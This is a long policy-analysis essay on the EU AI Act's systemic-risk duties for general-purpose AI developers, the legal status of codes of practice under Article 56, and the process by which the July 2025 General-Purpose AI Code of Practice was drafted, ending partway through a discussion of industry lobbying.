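# Codes of practice and the systemic-risk duties of general-purpose AI developers

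## The duties in the AI Act and the gap a code fills

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. Chapter V covers the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies that put such models on the European market have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, wherever they are based. For models already on the market by that date, they have until August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

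Developers of the most capable models have four further duties concerning what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 55(1), reproduced in full on the *Article 55* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists them. A developer must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm or get round its safeguards. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level and their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

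These duties do not specify when a safety team has done enough. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives a novice some help with a dangerous biological experiment. Article 55 requires the company to look for this risk and mitigate it, but does not set out how long testing should last, whether outsiders must take part, how much remaining help is tolerable, or when the company must hold the model back. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. This definition establishes what a company has to estimate, but no article sets an acceptable level of risk.

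The reporting and security duties have the same problem. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without "undue delay" but sets no number of days. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity but doesn't specify which attackers to defend against, and guarding a model against a lone thief is very different from guarding it against a foreign intelligence service. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55, however, applies to *models*, so a developer whose model is built into someone else's product has to work out when a failure of that product counts as an incident the developer must report.

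Drafting a law this way is reasonable because methods of testing models change within months, and a statute that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would have quickly become outdated. The drawback is that a company and its regulator can read the same sentence and disagree about what it requires, and whether the company is fined can depend on which reading is correct.

The legislature did not make these duties more specific when it later amended the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed and rewrote many rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

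### Which models carry the duties

The four duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the Act defines each part of that phrase. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is the company or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free.

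"Significant generality" is vague too, so the European Commission has a working test. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the test in its guidelines is whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^23 floating-point operations and whether the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one elementary arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the number of such steps used to train the model.

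The European Commission's *Article 53* sets the basic duties for providers of general-purpose models: to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly than the everyday phrase suggests. The definition covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that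 other firms make with it.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* summarises high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as those models improve. The European Commission accepts in its questions and answers on the subject that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to stronger AI.

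According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. It also enters if the Commission decides, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

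To make the capability test workable, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. A provider can challenge this presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*).

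Compute is a useful proxy because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. But it doesn't directly measure what the model can do, which is what matters. The European Commission concedes that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for instance because of their reach or scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

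*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that these tests miss for a different reason. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or intended function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version. Qureshi and colleagues considered seven steps, from intending a biological attack to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without laboratory measurements, and some researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the danger. The case for regulating ESM3 is therefore arguable, but the legal point does not depend on it.

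ESM3's training compute was below 10^25 operations, so the presumption does not apply. The Commission could still designate a model below that threshold, and the annex listing its criteria mentions biological sequences. But Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, and ESM3 fails the Commission's working test at the first step because it produces proteins, not human language. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give mixed guidance on whether ESM3 is general-purpose. One treats a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as signs of generality, which would include ESM3, while another illustrates generality with text, audio, images and video.

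Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate the model, or revise its guidelines without anyone else's consent. Amending the Act would be more robust but much slower.

### Five ways to fill in a broad duty

The same trade-off between authority and speed arises for the four duties in Article 55. EU law offers several instruments for specifying what a provider must do, and they differ a good deal in who writes them.

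A statute binds everyone it covers, but it is slow to pass and amend. The Commission proposes the text, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have to agree on it. The AI Act took from 2021 to 2024. The Digital Omnibus, which amended it, took under eight months, with an August deadline for the high-risk rules approaching. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) dates the draft to 19 November 2025, and the legislature adopted the final law on 8 July 2026. Few amendments will move faster, and several generations of models can come out in the time a normal amendment takes.

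The Commission can also adopt binding acts where a statute empowers it to. A delegated act supplements or amends less essential parts of the law, and Parliament and Council each have three months to object, extendable by another three. The Commission could change the 10^25 threshold this way. But the list of articles open to delegated acts, as updated by the Digital Omnibus, does not include Article 55, so a delegated act cannot add detail to the four duties. An implementing act, on which a committee of member-state representatives votes, could add that detail. The Act allows the Commission to adopt "common rules" by implementing act if a code of practice fails or proves inadequate.

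European product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission requests a technical standard, and European standardisation organisations draft it through committees of experts, many of them from industry, who work towards consensus. A company that complies with the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that it meets the duties the standard covers. The process often takes years, and the European Union gave late standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had not even requested a standard for the four duties on systemic risk when the code of practice came out in July 2025.

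Guidelines are faster, since the Commission writes them and can revise them whenever it likes. But they record only its own interpretation of the law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say, may interpret the law differently. The July 2025 guidelines mainly help a company determine whether the duties apply to it, which is where the 10^23 figure comes from. They leave open most of what a company should do about a dangerous capability.

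That leaves the code of practice, a document of commitments and measures that companies may sign and use to show that they comply. It is a form of co-regulation, in which the law sets the duty and a text drawn up with private parties fills in the detail. According to Holistic AI's *Article 56*, which gives the amended wording, a code should identify the type and nature of systemic risks and set out procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. Article 55 covers these matters only briefly. A code can also change without new legislation, since the AI Office may encourage its review as standards emerge. The original timetable allowed only nine months from the Act's entry into force to the deadline of 2 May 2025 for a finished text.

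A code is flexible but carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. It gives no presumption of conformity, and a provider may decline to sign it and demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Article 55 treats codes as a tool to use until a harmonised standard arrives. No standard was in sight in 2025, so codes were the only one of the two available.

### The AI Office, the AI Board and the code of July 2025

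Article 56 gives two public bodies a role in any code. One of them, the AI Office, is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. The Office invites providers to help draw up a code, and civil society, academics and other experts may support the work. It also receives the incident reports and supervises the providers, and national authorities have no competing jurisdiction over the models themselves. A company interpreting an unclear commitment is therefore dealing with the same office that helped produce the code and may later investigate the company.

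The AI Board, which represents the member states, shares the job of monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, but its formal role in approving them has shrunk. Under the Act as first adopted, the AI Office and the Board together assessed whether a code adequately covered the legal duties, and the Commission could then give the code "general validity" across the Union by implementing act. The Digital Omnibus removed the power to grant general validity. The Commission now makes a single assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. In its guidance on signing a later code for AI-generated content, the Commission says the new procedure has the same legal effects.

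The first code under Article 56 was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with input from many interested parties. It has three separately authored chapters. The Transparency chapter is largely a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter covers matters such as how a company's software collects training material from the web. Both serve the basic duties of Article 53 and are open to any provider of a general-purpose model. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. It is relevant to the small number of companies whose models fall under Article 55 and gives them a procedure for deciding, before release, whether a model's risks are acceptable.

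## From earlier European codes to Article 56, 2016 to 2024

The European Union had used voluntary codes for eight years before the AI Act provided for one on general-purpose models. These codes covered hate speech, disinformation and data protection, with mixed results. EU policymakers at first thought such codes too weak for European regulation but came to accept them as digital technology outpaced legislation, according to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an early-2025 article on the ambiguities in Article 56.

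### The codes before the AI Act

In May 2016 the Commission agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content where necessary. Organisations in the member states tested this promise by sending the companies notices for several weeks and counting the responses. In the first round, in late 2016, the companies reviewed 40 per cent of the notices within a day and removed 28 per cent of the reported content. By 2020 those figures had risen to 90 and 71 per cent, but in 2022 both had fallen to about 64 per cent. The figures show that the companies' performance improved while the Commission was watching closely and then declined, and the code contained no penalty for the decline. They don't measure how much hate speech stayed online, because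 the organisations chose which posts to report.

The 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation was harder to test. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it that October, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Their commitments included acting against fake accounts and making political advertising recognisable. Each company largely decided what to report. Facebook, for example, reported disabling about 2.2 billion fake accounts worldwide in the first quarter of 2019, but a regulator couldn't tell from that figure how many remained or whether Europeans saw less disinformation. The Commission's 2020 assessment found that companies applied the code unevenly and that it lacked common definitions and the key performance indicators needed to compare companies. Critics also objected that nobody could enforce it.

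A strengthened version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and reporting indicators. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, withdrew in May 2023. Its withdrawal exposed a basic weakness of free-standing codes, which companies can leave as soon as their promises become inconvenient. The withdrawal mattered less than it would have a year earlier, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, would soon require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they had signed a code.

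The Commission brought the disinformation code under that law in February 2025, with effect from July. Independent auditors now check the largest platforms against the commitments they have accepted. If a platform refuses an invitation to take part and does not properly explain why, the Commission may consider the refusal when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. But taking part does not by itself create a presumption that the platform complies. Some companies responded to the code's greater legal weight by committing to less. Before the change, Google told the Commission it would not take on the code's fact-checking commitments.

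Codes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by contrast, started with binding duties already in place. Trade associations and similar bodies write them, and a data protection authority approves them. A company can then use its adherence as one element in showing that it complies with the law. In some cases a code can also serve as a legal basis for sending personal data outside the EU. The first two codes that covered several countries, both for cloud computing companies, were not approved until 2021, three years after the GDPR began to apply. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* describes GDPR codes as probably the closest precedent for codes under the AI Act, since both connect a voluntary commitment to a statutory duty and a regulator. A company that leaves such a code is still bound by the duty.

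### How codes entered the AI Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and so no code of practice for them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament each added rules. The Council wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems through a Commission implementing act. The Parliament preferred general principles of trustworthy AI and a list of statutory duties for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. It also wanted the AI Office to hold regular talks with developers about compliance and good practice in self-governance. Neither institution proposed a code of practice.

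The idea seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, a few weeks before the negotiations ended, they circulated a "non-paper", an informal statement of their position. They opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their proposal, developers would also have had to produce model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, and European standards could have come later. The three governments wanted no sanctions at first but left room for them if companies broke their codes.

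The Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement on the text in December 2023 through a trilogue, the closed three-way negotiation that concludes most EU laws. They published no record of how codes got into the text, so the link to the non-paper is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because codes appear in neither the Parliament's nor the Council's earlier position but do appear in the text agreed a few weeks after the three governments asked for them.

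The result departed from the governments' request in two ways. Developers got statutory duties backed by fines, whereas the governments had wanted industry rules without sanctions at the start. The codes also became voluntary, so "mandatory" now describes only the duties. "Self-regulation" describes, at most, the means of meeting those duties, and even then only loosely, since Article 56 gives the AI Office the leading part in getting a code written.

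### Who takes part and what a code must cover

The AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes at EU level, taking international approaches into account. According to *Article 56 Codes of Practice* on the EU AI Act website, developers and national authorities can "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while outsiders "may support the process". These outsiders include downstream providers, the firms that build products on other companies' models. Developers thus have a somewhat stronger claim to take part than their critics do. There is a case for this, since only developers can sign the code and have to carry it out, and they know their models best, but it also gives the regulated companies a privileged chance to soften the rules.

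However, Article 56 does not specify who writes a code. It gives nobody a veto and requires no vote. The AI Office could therefore leave the drafting to companies, as happens under the GDPR, or give it to people with no stake in the outcome.

A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The basic duties in Article 53 include keeping technical documentation up to date and publishing a summary of training content, and the code should address how developers do the first and how much detail they give in the second. The procedures for systemic risk must take account of how risks can emerge along the value chain. For example, a model that seems harmless in a developer's own chat product may become dangerous after another firm connects it to laboratory equipment.

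Article 56 also addresses the Commission's complaint about the first disinformation code. A code should set out specific objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, with key performance indicators "as appropriate". Signatories should report regularly to the AI Office on their measures and the results, with lighter demands on smaller companies. The code should also take account of the interests of everyone concerned, including people affected by the models.

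But the AI Office need only "aim to ensure" most of this. The legal test for a finished code is whether it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code could therefore pass without any performance indicators, and the AI Office, like the Commission in 2020, would be unable to tell from companies' reports whether their efforts were working.

Once a code is ready, the AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to adhere to it. Those whose models pose no systemic risk can limit themselves to the part on Article 53. The Act does not clearly allow a company to accept the systemic-risk part and decline the rest.

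### What adherence proves

A company's signature has little legal value until the Commission has assessed the code and published its finding. The Commission published its finding on the 2025 code one day before the duties began to apply. Under Article 55(2), a developer of a model with systemic risk may then rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Article 53(4) contains the same rule for the basic duties.

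Three papers overstate this effect, and the mistake could matter a good deal to a company under investigation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that compliance with the code "provides a presumption of conformity" with the corresponding parts of the Act. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, say that companies that sign the code and abide by it get the same benefit. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* made the claim before the code was finished.

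Suppose a developer has run every test that the code calls for, but the AI Office suspects that the testing was still too weak to satisfy Article 55. With a presumption of conformity, the Office would have to accept that the developer complied unless there was good reason to conclude otherwise. Without one, the developer has to show that it complied, and the Office weighs its adherence to the code alongside everything else it knows about the model. That adherence may well be persuasive evidence, since the Commission has found that the code covers the legal duties.

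The code's first specific objective, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance while recognising that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it. This wording alone does not quite refute the three papers, because a rebuttable presumption is not conclusive evidence either.

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity but codes do not. The two may have become confused because the sentence on standards directly follows the sentence on codes. Although a recital cannot override an article, the legislature confirmed this reading of Article 55(2) in 2026, when it wrote in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

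It was also unclear which codes counted. Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code, and Article 56(6) as first adopted, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, contained two steps that might qualify as approval: the joint assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board, and the implementing act by which the Commission could "approve" a code and give it general validity. If only the implementing act qualified, companies that signed a code with only a favourable assessment would have gained no legal benefit.

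The Commission's public statements supported different views. Its questions and answers on the code suggested that adherence became a means of demonstrating compliance through an implementing act. But in its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) discussed the effects of adhering to a code "assessed as adequate". The second view, that an adequacy assessment is enough, fits better with the GDPR, under which a data protection authority approves a code and the Commission may separately give it general validity. The legislature now takes this view too, since recital 41 entitles companies to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently a slip for Article 55(2), because Article 54 is about the representatives whom foreign developers must appoint in the EU.

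### The dispute over general validity

The Act did not define "general validity", and lawyers differed widely on how it would affect a company that had refused to sign.

On the broader reading, the Commission could make a voluntary code binding on all developers. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares this with German labour law, where the state can extend an agreement between unions and employers to every firm in a sector, so that firms outside the agreement cannot undercut those within it. Similarly, an AI developer that pays for outside testing under the code could be undercut by a rival that refuses to sign and tests less. A milder version of this reading would keep the code as a way to prove compliance but make it the only acceptable way. This would make little practical difference to non-signatories, which would have to follow the code in either case.

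The narrower reading comes from the GDPR, where general validity concerns territory. A code begins with one national authority, and the Commission can extend its effect across the Union. Companies can still choose not to join. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* treats both readings as defensible but finds the narrower one hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, with good reason. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and its assessment of a code already counts in every member state, so territorial general validity would have added almost nothing.

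The broader reading was also hard to square with the rest of the Act, which lets companies choose whether to rely on a code and expressly gives those that decline the right to comply by other means. It would be odd for two undefined words in a paragraph about assessment to cancel that right. The negotiators may have taken the phrase from the GDPR without working out what effect it would have in a system with a single regulator.

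The Digital Omnibus made the dispute largely historical, though readers who look up Article 56 online may not realise it. Older copies, such as Mishcon de Reya's, still include the power to grant general validity. The *Article 56* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new paragraph 6 followed by the old one, so the Commission seems to make the assessment both alone and jointly with the AI Board, and general validity seems to remain. In the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the amending law replaces the whole of paragraph 6 with text that contains neither the joint assessment nor general validity. The version on the EU AI Act website, which was checked against the EU's consolidated text, matches this wording.

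The legislature's reason for removing general validity is also relevant to the old dispute. According to Recital 41, the Commission should keep powers to impose uniform conditions "only where strictly necessary", and codes with such limited legal effect do not need approval by implementing act. Lawmakers who believed that general validity could bind the whole industry would probably not have dismissed it so lightly. This is weak evidence of what the negotiators meant in 2023, but it suggests that by 2026 few in the legislature took the broader reading seriously.

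### Companies that stay outside, and fines

A developer of a model with systemic risk that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A developer that refuses to sign therefore still has all four duties. It has to describe its own methods and persuade the Commission that they achieve what Article 55 requires, whereas a signatory can show that it followed a text the Commission has already found adequate.

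The Act does not define "adequate" here, and it does not require the alternative to resemble the code. A company might test its models with methods not mentioned in the code and argue that they reveal more. That freedom is valuable because the best methods keep changing, but a company that uses it must show that its approach is adequate. The Commission has also indicated that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

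Codes also affect fines, under Article 101. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. In setting the amount, the Commission takes into account the commitments a provider has made in a code, and it may reduce the fine if the provider has carried them out.

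*The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that signatories could face additional penalties for breaking their commitments. This seems doubtful, because the Commission can fine a provider only for infringing the Act, failing to answer requests for information, disregarding measures the Commission has ordered, or denying access to a model for evaluation. A signatory that misses a deadline in the code may lose the benefit of having signed, and the lapse may help the Commission prove that it infringed Article 55, but the Commission would still have to establish an infringement of the Act.

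The same distinction limits how much a code can add to the law. If a code includes a measure that goes beyond Article 55, a signatory that ignores it breaks a commitment but not necessarily the law. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that if the Commission enforced voluntary extras as strictly as legal duties, companies would have little reason to promise more than the minimum. The article suggests either drawing a clear line between the two or protecting companies that try in good faith to keep their promises. Either approach would encourage ambitious promises but also make them easier to abandon.

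### Common rules and harmonised standards

The Commission could set common rules as a fallback if nobody finished a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. These rules would apply to every provider, whether or not it had signed a code. Developers who disliked a draft code therefore had a reason to stay in the process, since the Commission might otherwise write rules without them. The reason was not an overwhelming one, because the Commission "may" set common rules but does not have to.

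The Digital Omnibus removed general validity but kept this power, so the Commission can still write binding rules for the whole industry if it finds a code inadequate. If it finds the code adequate but an important developer refuses to sign, the Commission cannot use Article 56 to extend the code to that developer. It can only judge the developer's alternative methods and enforce Article 55 directly. To impose common rules on that developer, it would first have to find the code inadequate, which would also deprive the signatories of the text they had relied on.

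The committees that write harmonised standards work towards consensus, so determined opponents can delay or weaken a standard. Under Article 56, which does not require consensus, the drafters of a code can keep a measure that most participants oppose. But a code that no major developer would sign is of little use, which limits the drafters in practice. A standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

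The Act favours standards in the long run, since it lets developers rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published". That preference is questionable for models that change every few months. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that a regularly updated code might work better than a standard that is hard to keep current, and delays to the standards for high-risk AI have since strengthened that argument.

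The first standard might also cover only some of the four duties, and it would create a presumption only for those. If it covered only cybersecurity, a literal reading of Article 55(2) would end a developer's right to rely on the code for all four duties on the day the standard was published, including duties it did not cover, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. A more sensible reading would let developers keep relying on the code for the other three. Article 56(8) supports this reading because it directs the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards", which would make little sense if the first standard ended them.

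## Who drafted the code and how, July 2024 to July 2025

Article 56 does not specify who writes a code, so the AI Office had to decide. It chose 13 independent experts to draft the code and let about a thousand other people comment on their work. The experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, nearly ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties in the Act began to apply.

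### The timetable

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office opened a public consultation on what the code should contain and began looking for people to help draft it. The consultation drew 427 submissions by 18 September. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave applicants until 25 August. It required companies to have existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society organisations needed a presence there and had to show that they represented a group the code would affect. Academics and other experts could live anywhere but had to show expertise in at least one of the code's topics, and they took part as individuals.

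The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September. The Commission has since referred to more than 1,000 "stakeholders". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, put the number of approved organisations at nearly 400. These figures are compatible, since an organisation could presumably send several people and the academics took part as individuals.

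The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups, and anyone could join more than one. One group covered transparency and copyright, where the duties apply to all general-purpose model providers. The other three covered systemic risk. One worked on identifying and assessing risks, another on technical safeguards and cybersecurity, and the third on companies' internal risk management, including how they report serious incidents. The chairs of the three systemic-risk groups had merged their work into a single section by the second draft. The transparency and copyright group held separate meetings on its two topics from January 2025, and the four groups ended up producing three chapters.

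In each round, the chairs released a draft and the working groups discussed it online. Model providers and member-state representatives held their own meetings, and participants sent written comments. The chairs then rewrote the text.

| Text | Published | Form | General comments received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One document, 36 pages | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | One document, 66 pages | About 229 |
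| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents, with 61 pages on safety and security alone | About 158 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three separately authored chapters | None |

The fall in comments looks steeper than it was because the AI Office collected some later feedback on separate forms for particular working groups. But responses on the risk assessment group's form fell similarly, from about 150 on the second draft to 107 on the third. Some participants had probably run out of time or staff.

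Participants had little time to comment on the drafts. The call had allowed at most two weeks for written comments, and the later rounds allowed somewhat more. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) set a deadline of 15 January, which gave participants 27 days, including Christmas and New Year. They had 19 days for the third draft. The working groups began discussing the first draft four days after it appeared and the third draft six days after it appeared.

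The plan was to present a finished code in April 2025, just before the legal deadline of 2 May. The third draft, due in the week of 17 February, came out more than three weeks late. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reported that the chairs wanted more time to take in the feedback and make the text legally robust. The final text also missed the May deadline. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed this later delay partly to mounting criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Both explanations are plausible, and nine months was very little time to write a detailed rulebook with a thousand people commenting.

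The AI Office released no further public draft after 11 March, so most participants did not see the text again until it was finished four months later.

### The chairs and the AI Office

The call described the chairs' main task as synthesising other people's submissions and moderating the discussions, but in practice the chairs wrote the code. All three drafts appeared in their name, and their names are on the front pages of the final chapters.

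The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from among the experts who applied, judging them on expertise, ability to do the job and independence. They had to declare their interests and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. The AI Office did not pay them, and it warned them to expect weekly work and some intensive periods between September and April. Unpaid work on that scale favours people who already have a university salary, and most of those chosen were academics in computer science or AI governance. Only the chairs responsible for copyright were lawyers. Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the 13 included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament (MEP) working at Stanford.

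Before the work began, three MEPs from different political groups asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs and how they could produce an adequate code in so little time. According to Kroet, the Commission had not replied by the day it announced the chairs' names. Most of the chairs worked outside the EU, at universities in the US, UK and Canada or at a think tank based in the US and UK. This is odd for a group writing the detail of a European law, though many of the leading researchers on advanced AI models work in those countries.

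The chairs did not need anyone's agreement. Under the call, participants were to "aim to find common ground", with consensus as a goal, but they had no vote or veto. The chairs sometimes kept measures that most participants disliked. The AI Office had planned to give one chair a central role in keeping the parts of the code consistent but never appointed anyone to that role, which helps explain why the three chapters differ so much in style. The copyright chapter is dense legal prose, while the transparency chapter is built around a form.

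The AI Office influenced the code at almost every stage. It wrote the consultation questions, decided who was eligible to take part, published the drafts and gave the chairs legal advice. It also added a box to the second draft, pointing out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggesting that the chairs' material on the definition might belong in Commission guidelines instead. The box is a rare public sign of disagreement about how far the chairs' job extended.

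The Act lists the public summary of training content among the matters a code should cover, but the AI Office, not the chairs, wrote the template for that summary and asked participants in the code process only for comments. Providers have to fill in the template even if they decline to sign the code.

The EU had no close precedent for this arrangement. The trade associations and companies behind a GDPR code may pay consultants to help, but they control the text and are responsible for it. For a harmonised standard, the convenor of a drafting group must seek consensus as well as prepare the text. The AI Act barely provides for the role the chairs played, since Article 56 mentions independent experts only among the outsiders who may support the work.

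Civil society had wider access to the drafting of the code than it has to standard-setting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society organisations supplied only 9 per cent of the members of JTC21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. But JTC21 works by consensus, so a member can hold up a text by objecting to it, while a participant in the code process could only try to persuade the chairs.

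### Who could speak to the chairs

Model providers had the best access, because besides joining the working groups they met the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first of these for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The chairs led the discussion and asked the companies questions, for instance about their consultation submissions. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. To compensate, the AI Office promised to send summary minutes to everyone in the plenary.

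Other participants could submit written comments and attend large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. The chairs normally answered the ten most popular, though some participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that controversial questions were sometimes skipped. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and a staff member of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said they could react to other speakers only with emojis. A few people got speaking slots, but the deadline to apply could fall before the document under discussion was released.

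These restrictions were partly practical, because a meeting of several hundred people can't let everyone talk. The chairs could also hold private meetings with anyone who asked. But arranging these meetings took staff time, and many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process. Smaller groups also found it hard to combine their efforts. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

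Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own, but the chairs held one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible.

Member states played little part in drafting the code, although France, Germany and Italy had first suggested it. The national experts in the AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI first met on 27 November 2024, when the first draft was already out. The chairs presented their work to the full Board two weeks later and continued to meet its representatives in later rounds, but the Board mainly advised and observed. The national authorities that the Act calls for had no influence because none was operating before the code was finished. The European Parliament was better prepared, although Article 56 does not mention it, and its working group on the AI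 Act met the chairs in every round.

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process and used them to weaken the code. Their report draws on interviews with participants, many of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers.

The evidence of unequal access is strong, because the AI Office announced the provider workshops in advance. The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 organisations had no access to these workshops. The report's sources also said the AI Office never distributed the minutes it had promised, which would mean the other participants could not learn what the companies had argued or respond to it.

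It is harder to show that this access changed the text. In the report's best example, the second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical words, that assessing it should be optional. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider.

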